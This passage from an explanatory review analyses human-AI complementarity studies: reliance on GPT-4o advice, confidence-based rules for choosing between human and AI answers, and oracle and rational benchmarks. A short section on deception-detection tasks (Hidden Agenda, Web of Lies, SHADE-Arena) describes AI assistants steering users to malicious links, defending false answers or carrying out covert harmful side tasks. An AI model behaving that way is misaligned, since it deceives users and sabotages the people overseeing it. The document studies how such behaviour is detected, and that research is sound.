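| First answers 36.0%, advice 50%, agreement 12.9% | Best possible performance of at least 73.1% | 62.1% |
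| First answers 36.0%, advice 50%, best possible 62.1% | Agreement in at least 23.9% of trials | 12.9% |
| First answers 36.0%, best possible 62.1%, agreement 12.9% | Advice right at most 39.0% of the time | 50% |
| Advice 50%, best possible 62.1%, agreement 12.9% | First answers right at most 25.0% of the time | 36.0% |

Rounding cannot explain a gap of 11 points, and chance cannot easily explain it either. The researchers drew the advice at random, so the share of correct advice could differ from 50 percent. But 397 people answered two questions each, and over those 794 trials the share would rarely be more than 4 points from 50.

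Random advice allows a separate estimate of the benchmark. Half of the people who were right at first should have received right advice, so the person and the advice should both have been right in about 18 percent of trials. Best possible performance would then be about 68 percent, and chance would rarely move it by more than 3 points. The published 62.1 percent is too low to fit this estimate. The published agreement rate of 12.9 percent is also too low, because agreements include every trial in which both were right.

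The rest of the paper does not resolve the conflict. It compares first and final answers in each condition, but best possible performance depends on comparing first answers with the advice. The appendices include the questions, samples of the advice and further analyses of confidence, but not the number of LSAT trials in which both the person and the AI were right. Resolving the conflict would require the data from individual trials.

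The conflict does not affect the finding that accuracy rose from 36.0 to 46.1 percent, because the calculation of that gain involves neither the benchmark nor the number of agreements. The shortfall and the share of the possible gain do depend on which figures are correct:

| Best possible performance | Shortfall | Share of the possible gain realised |
|---|---|---|
| 62.1% (published) | 16.0 points | 39% |
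| 68.0% (expected with random advice) | 21.9 points | 32% |
| 73.1% (lowest value consistent with 12.9% agreement) | 27.0 points | 27% |

In every row, people failed to use most of the right answers the advice could have added. The size of the loss is uncertain, and 16 points is the smallest of the three estimates.

### Accuracy on the jars

For the jars, Bo and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the true number, as a percentage of that number. People working alone were off by 45.7 percent on average. With advice they were off by 47.0 percent, not a significant change. Always choosing the closer of the person's first estimate and the AI's would have reduced the average error to 29.0 percent. The shortfall, measured in error instead of accuracy, was 18.0 percentage points.

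An average of the two estimates can sometimes be closer to the truth than either, but the oracle cannot submit one.

The advice did reduce a general tendency to guess too low. Counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, the average error went from −20.2 percent to −5.6 percent. The typical estimate did not become more accurate, however. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so this average can move toward zero even when individual estimates are no closer to the truth. If one person guesses 200 for a jar of 400 beans and another guesses 600, their average signed error is zero, but both are off by 50 percent.

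People rarely copy an estimate exactly, so the researchers measured reliance by the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Someone who starts at 300, sees advice of 500 and ends at 400 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. The measure becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. Moving from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544 gives a weight of −69.3, and the researchers excluded such extreme values when they analysed the weights.

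How often people relied on the advice depends on how large a shift counts as reliance. They moved their estimates at least slightly towards the advice in 79.7 percent of trials, more than halfway in 60.7 percent, and almost all the way in 32.7 percent. These figures exclude trials in which the first estimate was already within about 10 percent of the advice, which the researchers treated as agreement.

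### How the interventions changed reliance

On the LSAT, people who saw plain advice followed it 66 percent of the time when it was useful and rejected it 44 percent of the time when it was wrong. The second rate includes people whose own first answer was also wrong. Bo and colleagues combine the two into an *appropriate reliance ratio*, the rate at which people follow useful advice divided by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow useful and wrong advice equally often, so their choices show no ability to tell the two apart.

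| LSAT condition | Followed useful advice | Rejected wrong advice | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. They also made people follow less of the useful advice, although these decreases were not significant. Only the disclaimer improved both rates, and only its ratio was significantly higher than plain advice's. The researchers conclude that a simple, fixed warning can work better than more specialised methods.

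The evidence for the disclaimer is weak. Its p-value, the probability of seeing an improvement at least that large if the disclaimer had no effect, was .04, just under the usual threshold of .05. This was the best result of three comparisons. The p-values also appear to be one-sided, counting chance differences in only one direction. In one comparison on the jars, two conditions had the same rate to the precision reported, yet the p-value was .5, where a two-sided test would have given about 1. If the test for the disclaimer was one-sided, its two-sided p-value is about .08, which is not significant.

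The disclaimer did not clearly help with the jars either. For each condition and definition of reliance, the table below gives the percentage of the time people followed useful advice, then the percentage of the time they rejected unhelpful advice.

| Jar condition | Any move towards the advice | More than halfway | Almost all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 91% / 15% | 80% / 39% | 47% / 68% |
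| Disclaimer | 91% / 22% | 74% / 47% | 39% / 79% |
| Highlighting | 93% / 23% | 80% / 42% | 30% / 77% |
| Implicit answer | 67% / 43% | 45% / 55% | 34% / 67% |

No intervention significantly improved the ratio under any of the three definitions. With the implicit answer, many people ignored the advice altogether, perhaps because they did not think the calculation was worth the effort. With highlighting, people still moved towards the advice but less often adopted it completely.

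One of the p-values for the jars looks wrong. When the researchers counted any move toward the advice as reliance, the implicit answer reduced the use of helpful advice from 91 to 67 percent (p < .001). When they counted only moves of more than halfway, the drop was larger, from 80 to 45 percent, but the reported p-value is .17.

Highlighting worked better in a study by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), where colour-coding helped people notice errors when they used an LLM to search for information, and their decisions became more accurate. The type of task may explain the difference. If an LLM states an incorrect fact, highlighting can point to the part that needs checking. On a logic question, GPT-4o may have several likely choices for the next word even though its argument is sound, or it may produce a bad argument with no unusual words.

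### Why better reliance did not clearly improve accuracy

None of the interventions significantly changed accuracy on the LSAT. This is compatible with the better ratios because, as Schoeffer and colleagues emphasise, how people rely on advice needs to be measured separately from how good their decisions are.

Part of the explanation is that highlighting and the implicit answer led people to keep more right answers when the advice was wrong, but also to correct fewer wrong answers when it was right. People's first answers were also wrong in 64 percent of trials, so rejecting wrong advice often left them with a wrong answer anyway.

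A rough calculation shows how small the effects on accuracy probably were. With random advice, people should have received useful advice in about 32 percent of trials, half of the 64 percent in which they were wrong at first. They should have received harmful advice in about 18 percent, half of the 36 percent in which they were right. Multiplying these shares by the changes in the reliance rates gives an estimate for each intervention, in percentage points:

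| Intervention | Effect through useful advice | Effect through harmful advice | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | +1.6 | +2.2 | +4 |
| Highlighting | −4.5 | +3.2 | −1 |
| Implicit answer | −2.6 | +3.4 | +1 |

The estimate assumes that people reject wrong advice at the same rate whether their own answer was right or wrong, which may not be true. But even if the disclaimer raised accuracy by 4 points, the experiment was too small to detect it. Each condition had about 200 LSAT trials, so a difference in accuracy would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect changes in the appropriate reliance ratio, not in accuracy.

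The ratio can also be high when people get little benefit from the advice. Suppose one person follows 10 percent of useful advice and 2 percent of wrong advice, while another follows 90 and 50 percent, respectively. The first has a ratio of 5 and the second 1.8. But with the same shares of useful and harmful advice as above, the first would gain about 3 points of accuracy and the second about 20.

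### Confidence after wrong decisions

People rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the advice. On the LSAT, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice than when they made the right one. This difference was significant across the four conditions combined, but the only individual condition where it was significant was highlighting, which is meant to show people where to be careful.

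Bo and colleagues interpret this as poor calibration, meaning that people's confidence did not match the quality of their decisions. Some of it may instead reflect the effect of following advice. Confidence tended to rise more when people switched to the AI's answer, and the reliance rates imply that switches made up roughly 60 percent of wrong decisions but only about 45 percent of right ones. Wrong decisions could therefore show a larger average rise in confidence even if switching to a bad answer raised it no more than switching to a good one.

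Other research supports the idea that advice itself is reassuring. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 300 people were randomly assigned to plan an event with or without AI advice. Receiving advice increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

The disclaimer did somewhat better among people who followed the advice on the LSAT. Their confidence rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right, which did not happen in the other conditions. For the jars, only the implicit answer significantly improved how well people's confidence matched the quality of their decisions. The researchers suggest that some people in that condition knew the advice could help them but did not want to do the calculation.

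At the end of the experiment, people gave the plain advice the highest average ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and making them more confident, and rated highlighted advice significantly lower on all three. People who often used LLMs rated the advice higher, but they were no more likely to follow it.

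## How close automatic selection rules come to the oracle

In the GPT-4o experiment, people decided for themselves whether to follow the advice. A computer can make that choice instead, using a rule fixed in advance to pick between answers that the person and the AI gave separately. The shortfall then shows how often the rule picked a wrong answer when a right one was available, not whether people trusted the AI too much or too little.

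The simplest rules submit the AI's answer when the AI is confident and the person's answer when it is not. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on a wide range of questions and compared them with the oracle.

### The questions, the people and the rules

Xu and colleagues took 1,886 questions from nine existing test sets. Six cover knowledge, reasoning and reading, from web searches for simple facts to graduate-level science. The other three test whether people and AI can detect deception by having them judge whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a transcript is suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, a friendly AI tutor may be steering the user towards a dangerous link. In Web of Lies, the assistant may be defending a false answer. In SHADE-Arena, it may be carrying out a harmful task alongside the one it was assigned.

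GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times. Its most common answer was used as the AI's answer, and the average confidence it stated when giving that answer was used as its confidence. The 420 lay participants, recruited from Prolific, also answered the questions and rated their own confidence. The human answer to each question was a majority vote among three participants, so the human member of the team is a small group rather than one person. Voting raised human accuracy from 43.5 to 49.9 percent.

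Participants could search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Some of their answers may therefore repeat an AI's mistakes.

GPT-5-mini scored 98.3 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions, which left almost no room for people to improve on its answers. The researchers dropped that set and kept 1,586 questions. They used 634 to set up the rules and the other 952 to test them.

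Setting up the rules began with calibration, which adjusts confidence so that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. The researchers then chose the thresholds that worked best for each task, treating the three deception sets as one task. They compared three rules:

- *One threshold:* submit the human answer if the AI's confidence is below a threshold.
- *Two thresholds:* submit the human answer if the AI's confidence is below one threshold and the human confidence is above another.
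- *One threshold and a comparison:* submit the human answer if the AI's confidence is below a threshold and no higher than the human confidence.

### Four questions gained out of a possible 85

The 952 test questions divide as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 390 | 85 | 475 |
| **Human wrong** | 266 | 211 | 477 |
| **Total** | 656 | 296 | 952 |

The human answers were right on 475 of the 952 questions (49.9 percent) and the AI's on 656 (68.9 percent). The oracle misses only the 211 questions that both got wrong, so it scores 741, or 77.8 percent. The headroom over the AI, the better member, is the 85 questions where only the human answer was right, or 8.9 percentage points.

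The two best rules each scored 69.3 percent. That is 660 questions, four more than the AI alone. The *capture rate* is the share of the headroom that a rule gains:

$$\text{capture rate} = \frac{660-656}{741-656} = \frac{4}{85} = 4.7 \text{ percent}.$$

Xu and colleagues report that only nine of the 85 questions went to the human side. Since the net gain was four, the rule must also have given up five questions that the AI alone had right.

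Nine gains against five losses could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues had planned for a larger effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had reported a gain of 1.6 points on a fact-checking task, and reliably detecting a gain of that size takes about 1,500 questions. Xu and colleagues had only 952 test questions and found a gain a quarter as large. They estimate that their study had a 5.4 percent chance of detecting a gain that small, compared with the 5 percent chance that a rule with no advantage would pass the same test.

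The experiment therefore can't show whether the rule is better than using the AI for everything, but the rule captured little of the headroom. With nine gains and five losses, a 95 percent interval for the net gain runs from about −3 to 11 questions, and the upper end is only 13 percent of the 85 questions of headroom.

The headroom was reduced because human and AI errors tended to fall on the same questions. If the errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 0.501 × 0.311 = 15.6 percent of questions, and the oracle would have scored 84.4 percent. It actually scored 6.6 points lower, which corresponds to an error correlation φ of 0.28.

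About half of that difference comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist academic questions, the human side scored 12.5 percent and the AI 19.3 percent, so they shared many errors whether or not they found the same questions hard. Calculating the expected number of shared errors for each task and adding them up gives an oracle score of 80.9 percent. The remaining 3 points come from questions within a task that were hard for both.

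### Why confidence was a poor guide

A rule that always knew when the AI was wrong would match the oracle. It could send all 296 of the AI's errors to the human side, gain 85 questions and lose none. GPT-5-mini's confidence was too weak a signal for this:

| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only the human side | 85 | 65% |
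| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The AI was least confident on the questions that nobody got right, where switching to the human answer gains nothing. Its confidence was only moderately lower on questions where switching would have helped than on those where it would have done harm. AI confidence averaged 25 percent on the nine questions that the rule sent to the human side and 70 percent on the 76 that it missed.

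The human side was right 29 percent of the time when the AI was wrong (85 of 296) and wrong 41 percent of the time when the AI was right (266 of 656). If those rates held at every level of confidence, a rough calculation suggests that switching to the human side's answer would gain more correct answers than it lost only when the AI's chance of being right was below about 41 percent. At 70 percent, keeping the AI's answer would be the better choice on average, even though it turned out badly on those 76 questions.

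A better threshold would not have helped much. Xu and colleagues tried every possible threshold on the test questions themselves, which means choosing the rule after seeing the answers. The best score was 69.5 percent, a gain of six questions instead of four. Adding people's confidence as a second signal did not raise that score.

Confidence was least useful for detecting deception. The researchers tested 39 ways of calculating it by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On a sample of 191 questions from all the tasks, the best method gave the right answer higher confidence 81 percent of the time. On the deception questions, every method did so about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Calibration cannot fix this, because it changes the confidence values but hardly changes their order.

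### Headroom by task

| Task | Questions | Human | AI | Oracle | Headroom | Gained by the two-threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web research) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 92.8% | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 89.4% | 8.9 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 68.5% | 6.9 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 78.4% | 10.2 | 1.1 |
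| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 25.0% | 5.7 | 0 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 11.7 | 0 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 11.7 | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 79.7% | 21.9 | 0 |

The rule's whole gain came from three questions in FACTS Search and one in GPQA Diamond. The deception tasks make up 19 percent of the test questions but 33 percent of the headroom, and the rule gained nothing on them. Xu and colleagues consider deception detection a particularly promising area for combining people and AI.

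The evidence for that is limited. SHADE-Arena's headroom of 21.9 points comes from 14 of 64 questions, and with a sample that small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 33 points. Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies contribute seven questions each.

Much of this headroom could also be luck. Each deception question has only two answers, so random guessing would correct half of the AI's errors on average. On SHADE-Arena, the human side corrected 14 of the AI's 27 errors, while guessing would have corrected 13 or 14. Across all three deception tasks, the human side corrected 28 of the AI's 49 errors, while guessing would have corrected 24 or 25.

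SHADE-Arena's answer key may also mislabel some transcripts. The researchers labelled a transcript as innocent if the agent finished its assigned task but not the harmful one. A transcript of failed sabotage could therefore count as innocent, and someone who correctly found it suspicious would be marked wrong.

The researchers read the questions on which the human side and the AI disagreed and found patterns suggesting that some of the differences are real. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation, such as an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as disguised links. In FACTS Search, people did better on questions that needed a single lookup, and the AI did better on questions that required linking several facts. A rule could use such features instead of confidence. But the researchers found these patterns in small samples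 and after they knew who had been right, so the patterns need testing on new questions.

On GPQA Diamond, the right answer was always the first option, and people chose it 38 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the first option on the other multiple-choice sets. A habit of picking the first option may explain some of the nine questions that only the human side got right, and so some of the headroom.

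### What happened to the oracle when people saw AI suggestions

Since the rules could not find many questions where people would do better, Xu and colleagues also tried to help people do better on the questions where the AI was least confident. A new group of 46 people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. On the 122 test questions compared, the AI alone scored 37.7 percent. For each condition, the oracle chooses between the AI's answer and the answer people gave in that condition.

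| | Human accuracy without suggestions | Human accuracy with suggestions | Oracle without suggestions | Oracle with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person counted separately | 28.4% | 38.3% | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| Majority vote | 35.2% | 38.5% | 53.3% | 51.6% |

Individuals became 9.9 points more accurate, but the oracle gained only 3.3 points. The oracle is already correct on every question the AI gets right, so it improves only when people do better on the others. Suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second change was not significant. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, these gains account for 6.6 and 3.3 of the 9.9 points, and only the 3.3 points raise the oracle's score.

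With majority votes, the oracle's score fell slightly, by two questions. One likely reason is that the suggestions made people's mistakes more alike. When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61 percent of the time. Voting corrects errors when people make different ones, and it raised accuracy by 6.8 points for people who worked without suggestions but by only 0.2 points for those who saw them.

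These changes are small for a sample of 122 questions. The researchers also found afterwards that they had broken ties inconsistently for 14 questions when selecting this subset, and they left the correction for a later version.

A second form of help worked worse. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, people answered those it was unsure of, and it then assembled a final answer. This helped with research questions that need several lookups. It failed every time on the deception tasks, because GPT-5-mini broke up the conversation's topic instead of asking whether the assistant was being deceptive. It turned one transcript, in which a tutor tried to get the user to click on a malicious link, into ten questions about gardening. The combined system scored no higher than 69.3 percent on the full set of 952 questions with either form of help.

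### A fact-checking system that gained more

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the one-threshold rule with more success. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI system searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with the most common one. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6 percent.

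The rule sent 280 sentences to people, those on which the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. On these, the human vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. The advantage of 10.8 points on 280 sentences raised accuracy on the full set by

$$10.8 \times \frac{280}{1918} = 1.6 \text{ points},$$

from 87.7 to 89.3 percent, a significant improvement. The AI was wrong on 12.3 percent of all sentences, so the headroom cannot have been larger than that, and the rule captured at least 13 percent of it.

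The two studies differ most on the cases where the AI was unsure. In the fact-checking study, people were clearly better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the human vote scored 35.2 percent on the 122 low-confidence questions, slightly below the AI's 37.7 percent. Low confidence in that study mostly identified questions that were hard for both people and the AI. FACTS Search, the task most like fact-checking, was an exception. The human vote scored 45 percent on its low-confidence questions and the AI scored 30 percent, though there were only 20 of these questions.

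Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The exaggeration is probably small, because the combined system was more accurate than the AI at a range of thresholds below 74 percent.

Confident errors limited this system too. The AI's accuracy on the 1,638 sentences it kept works out at about 92 percent, so it made roughly 125 errors that no person had a chance to correct. The 280 sentences sent to people contained about 111 AI errors. Even if people had judged all 280 perfectly, the system would have reached only 93.5 percent accuracy.

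Better human answers raised the whole system's score. When raters could see the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, their vote was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, and the system scored 91.3 percent. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since many of the raters had done the task before. In a later round, the system scored 90.3 percent with more experienced raters working without help, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

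### A chess selector that learned who plays better where

A rule can also be trained to recognise the situations in which each member of a team does better, instead of relying on confidence. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) did this in *Modeling the Centaur* with a team of two chess programs, Maia and Leela. Maia learned to imitate human play from human games, while Leela learned only by playing against itself. Whenever the two recommended different moves, a selector chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against a third program, Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

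| Player or selector | Average score per game | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 | |
| Maia alone (better member) | 0.400 | 0% |
| Strong chess engine as selector, best version | 0.501 | 25% |
| Trained selector | 0.544 | 36% |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 | 100% |

The strong engine judged the two moves by how good each one was. Making it stronger barely helped, although at full strength it would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it overestimated how well Maia and Leela would play the rest of the game, so it favoured moves that would work if an expert were playing.

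The trained selector learned from the results of earlier games to predict which program would do better from a given position. It saw only the board, not the recommended moves. When the programs were about equally strong, it worked better than the selector with chess expertise, a strong engine. The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions. With the first, both selectors still outperformed the better program, and the strong engine did so by a larger margin. With the next two, neither selector did, although the oracle showed that considerable improvement was still possible. By then, the weaker program was useful for only a few important moves, which were hard to find.

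The capture rates call for some caution. The oracle played out both options against an exact copy of the opponent and picked the one with the better result. Part of its lead therefore comes from knowing how Stockfish would reply, which no selector can know during a game. The experiment also used no human players, and each selector was trained for one pair and one opponent.

### When shared errors rule out a gain

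Correlated errors reduce the headroom, as the formula for φ shows, and can also make the remaining headroom impossible to capture. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove that when the correlation is above a certain level, no rule that uses only the two answers and each member's confidence can beat the better member. In their model, each member receives noisy evidence, and stronger evidence produces higher confidence. If the errors are highly correlated, the members tend to disagree only when both have weak evidence, so their confidence is a poor indicator of who is right.

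The proof is more useful for explaining this mechanism than for calculating the exact threshold. Guo and colleagues derive their simple formula for two-option questions on which both members do little better than chance. For two members who are each right 80 percent of the time, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1, while their explanation gives 0.8. They also tested the theory on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. Pairs below the predicted threshold gained an average of 4.2 points over the better member, and pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

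The model assumes that confidence is reasonably calibrated, and Guo and colleagues say that overconfident language models violate this assumption. For GPT-5-mini on the deception tasks, confidence was uninformative even though human and AI errors overlapped little.

A person who is less accurate than a model can still improve the team's decisions if confidence tracks accuracy and the two make different errors. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, an older language model, to tell real study results from altered ones. They combined the answers by giving more weight to more confident ones. With one person, one model and two options, this amounts to choosing the answer with more weight. Adding a human improved every team of models, even though the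 models were more accurate than the humans. When the researchers ignored confidence, the advantage was no longer reliable. They had avoided the best models available because a person may have nothing to add to a far more accurate model.

All these rules require some knowledge of how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who makes numerical forecasts without knowing how accurate the AI's forecasts are. If the person knew, almost any new information in the AI's forecasts would help. Without that knowledge, the person can still be sure of improving if the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, improvement is guaranteed only if the AI is more informative or the person is less accurate. Improvement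 here is measured against the person alone, not against the more accurate of the person and the AI.

Errors in real forecasts were mostly positively correlated. The correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5-family models was 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for predictions of the results of social science experiments. Some correlation is expected, since a surprising event makes every cautious forecast wrong in the same direction.

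Byun and Wilder tried to reduce the correlation by changing the model's instructions, for example asking it to correct likely human errors or to argue against the obvious view. The correlation became negative only once, when they asked for contrarian predictions about the social science experiments. The model's own squared error rose by 23 percent, but combining its predictions with the human ones reduced the human error by 6 percent instead of 3.

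## How much of the shortfall could have been avoided

Confidence rules captured only a small part of the headroom, and some of the rest may be unattainable because the oracle is given the correct answers and a team is not. If a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice, the shortfall grows by one question, even if they made the best choice the available information allowed.

### Lucky guesses raise the benchmark

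Suppose an AI is right on 80 percent of yes/no questions, and its partner answers every question by flipping a coin. The coin is right on half of the questions the AI gets wrong, so best possible performance is

$$80 + 20 \times 0.5 = 90 \text{ percent}.$$

Because the coin adds no information, the team cannot expect to do better than the 80 percent it would score by following the AI every time. The remaining 10 points are therefore unavoidable, but the usual way of splitting the shortfall would still label them all over-reliance.

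With five options, a guess is right one time in five, and the benchmark is 84 percent. More guessers push it towards 100 percent. If *n* people guess independently among *m* options, the oracle fails only when the AI and all the guessers are wrong, so

$$\text{best possible performance} = 1 - 0.2 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^n.$$

| Number of guessers | Two options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
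| 1 | 90% | 84% |
| 2 | 95% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 97.9% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

However many guessers join, the best policy is to ignore them.

Language models can also be right by luck, since their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly. If the models succeed or fail independently, at least one of them is right 65 percent of the time. But a rule that picks one model before seeing its answer is right only 10 percent of the time.

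Chen measured the effect with 11 open models and 30 stored answers from each model to each question. Chen compared the oracle with a selector that picks the model with the best chance on each question, without information about which answers will be right. The oracle's lead was 0.4 points on school maths problems, 3.5 on competition maths and 5.1 on graduate-level science. These figures assume that the models' luck is independent. If models tend to get lucky on the same attempts, the lead is smaller and could be zero.

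The luck in people's first answers is harder to measure, because a person can't answer the same question afresh 30 times. One rough method is to assume that people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options. In the GPT-4o experiment, people working alone got 36 percent of the five-option LSAT questions right. Under this assumption, they knew 20 percent of the answers and guessed a fifth of the other 80 percent correctly, which adds 16 points. About half of those lucky guesses would have been on questions where the advice was wrong, raising the benchmark by 8 points, half the size of the published 16-point shortfall. The assumption is crude, because LSAT questions contain tempting wrong options and people can often rule some options out. But luck can still make up a large part of the benchmark on hard questions.

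### An ideal decision-maker without the answer key

A fairer comparison would be with someone who makes the best possible use of the information but does not know the truth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define such a benchmark. (This is a separate paper from the 2026 proof about correlated errors by Guo, Wu and Yiu.)

Some researchers object to judging each choice by its outcome. A doctor who follows an AI that is right on 95 percent of similar scans has made a sensible choice, even if the AI is wrong on this one. Judging by outcome also treats all mistakes alike. Following the AI when it is slightly less likely to be right than the person lowers accuracy only a little on average, while following it when it is far less likely to be right lowers accuracy a lot.

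The framework imagines a decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and then has to submit one of the two. For each case, let *p*<sub>H</sub> be the chance that the person's answer is right given all this information, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the chance that the AI's answer is right. Guo and colleagues first define two scores:

$$\text{rational baseline} = \max(\text{average } p_H,\ \text{average } p_A)$$

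$$\text{rational benchmark} = \text{average of } \max(p_H,\ p_A)$$

The *rational baseline* is the score of someone who must follow the same member on every case, so it equals the accuracy of the better member. The *rational benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who, on each case, picks the member more likely to be right. The oracle follows the same rule but knows who is right, so the probabilities it compares are always 0 or 1.

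The rational benchmark therefore lies between the better member's accuracy and best possible performance. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves the same ordering for rules that choose among language models. The ideal decision-maker does no better than the better member if its information never gives it reason to choose anyone else. It reaches best possible performance only if its information always identifies a correct member when there is one.

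Guo and colleagues then ask why a real team falls below the rational benchmark. They measure how often the team follows the AI when the two members disagree. Next, they calculate the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach while following the AI in the same share of disagreements. This *constrained benchmark* separates two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{\text{rational benchmark} - \text{constrained benchmark}}{\text{rational benchmark} - \text{rational baseline}}$$

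$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{\text{constrained benchmark} - \text{team's score}}{\text{rational benchmark} - \text{rational baseline}}$$

*Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong cases. The denominator is the most the ideal decision-maker could gain over the better member, so a loss of 0.5 means that half of that possible gain was lost. The scores can be accuracies or can give more weight to serious errors, such as a missed cancer.

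### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions. Exactly one of them is right each time, so the oracle gets all 100. The questions come in two kinds that the team could learn to recognise. The AI is right on 80 percent of the 60 questions of the first kind, and the person is right on 70 percent of the 40 questions of the second kind.

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the first kind and the person on the second, and gets

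$$60 \times 0.8 + 40 \times 0.7 = 48 + 28 = 76$$

questions right. Now suppose the team follows the AI in 80 of the 100 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who had to do the same would follow it on all 60 questions of the first kind and on 20 of the second, where the AI is right only 30 percent of the time. That gives 48 + 6 + 14 = 68 right answers. If the team instead picks its 80 questions at random, it gets 80 percent of the 60 questions on which the AI is right and 20 percent of the 40 on which the person is right, or 48 + 8 = 56.

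| Decision-maker | When it follows the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | whenever the AI is right | 100 |
| Ideal decision-maker | on all 60 questions of the first kind | 76 |
| Ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI 80 times | on the first kind and on 20 of the second | 68 |
| Better member | always | 60 |
| Team | on 80 questions at random | 56 |

The team answered 44 questions wrong that the oracle would have got right. Of these errors, 24 were unavoidable, 8 came from following the AI at the wrong rate, and 12 came from following it on the wrong questions. If the 100 disagreements arose in a test of 400 questions, and the team kept every answer its members agreed on, the shortfall would be 11 percentage points, of which 6 would be unavoidable.

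The usual split misleadingly makes over-reliance look like this team's main problem, because the team followed wrong advice on 32 questions and rejected right advice on only 12. If the person trusted the AI less and the team followed it on only 60 questions, still chosen at random, the score would fall from 56 to 52. Following the AI every time would raise it to 60. Reducing trust helps only if the team can tell which advice to reject. Until it can, it cannot recover even the 8 answers lost by following the AI at the wrong rate.

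Even the ideal decision-maker follows wrong advice on 12 questions and rejects right advice on another 12. Nobody could eliminate these errors without more information.

How much of the shortfall is unavoidable depends on what the team can tell about each question. If the two kinds of question looked identical, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI every time and get 60 right, so 40 of the 44 lost answers would be unavoidable. If a further clue identified some of the AI's remaining errors, the rational benchmark would rise above 76. The oracle would score 100 in all these cases.

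Dividing each loss by the possible gain of 76 − 60 = 16 answers gives a reliance loss of 0.5 and a discrimination loss of 0.75. They add up to more than 1 because the team did worse than its better member.

### Hotel reviews: an AI too strong for its partners

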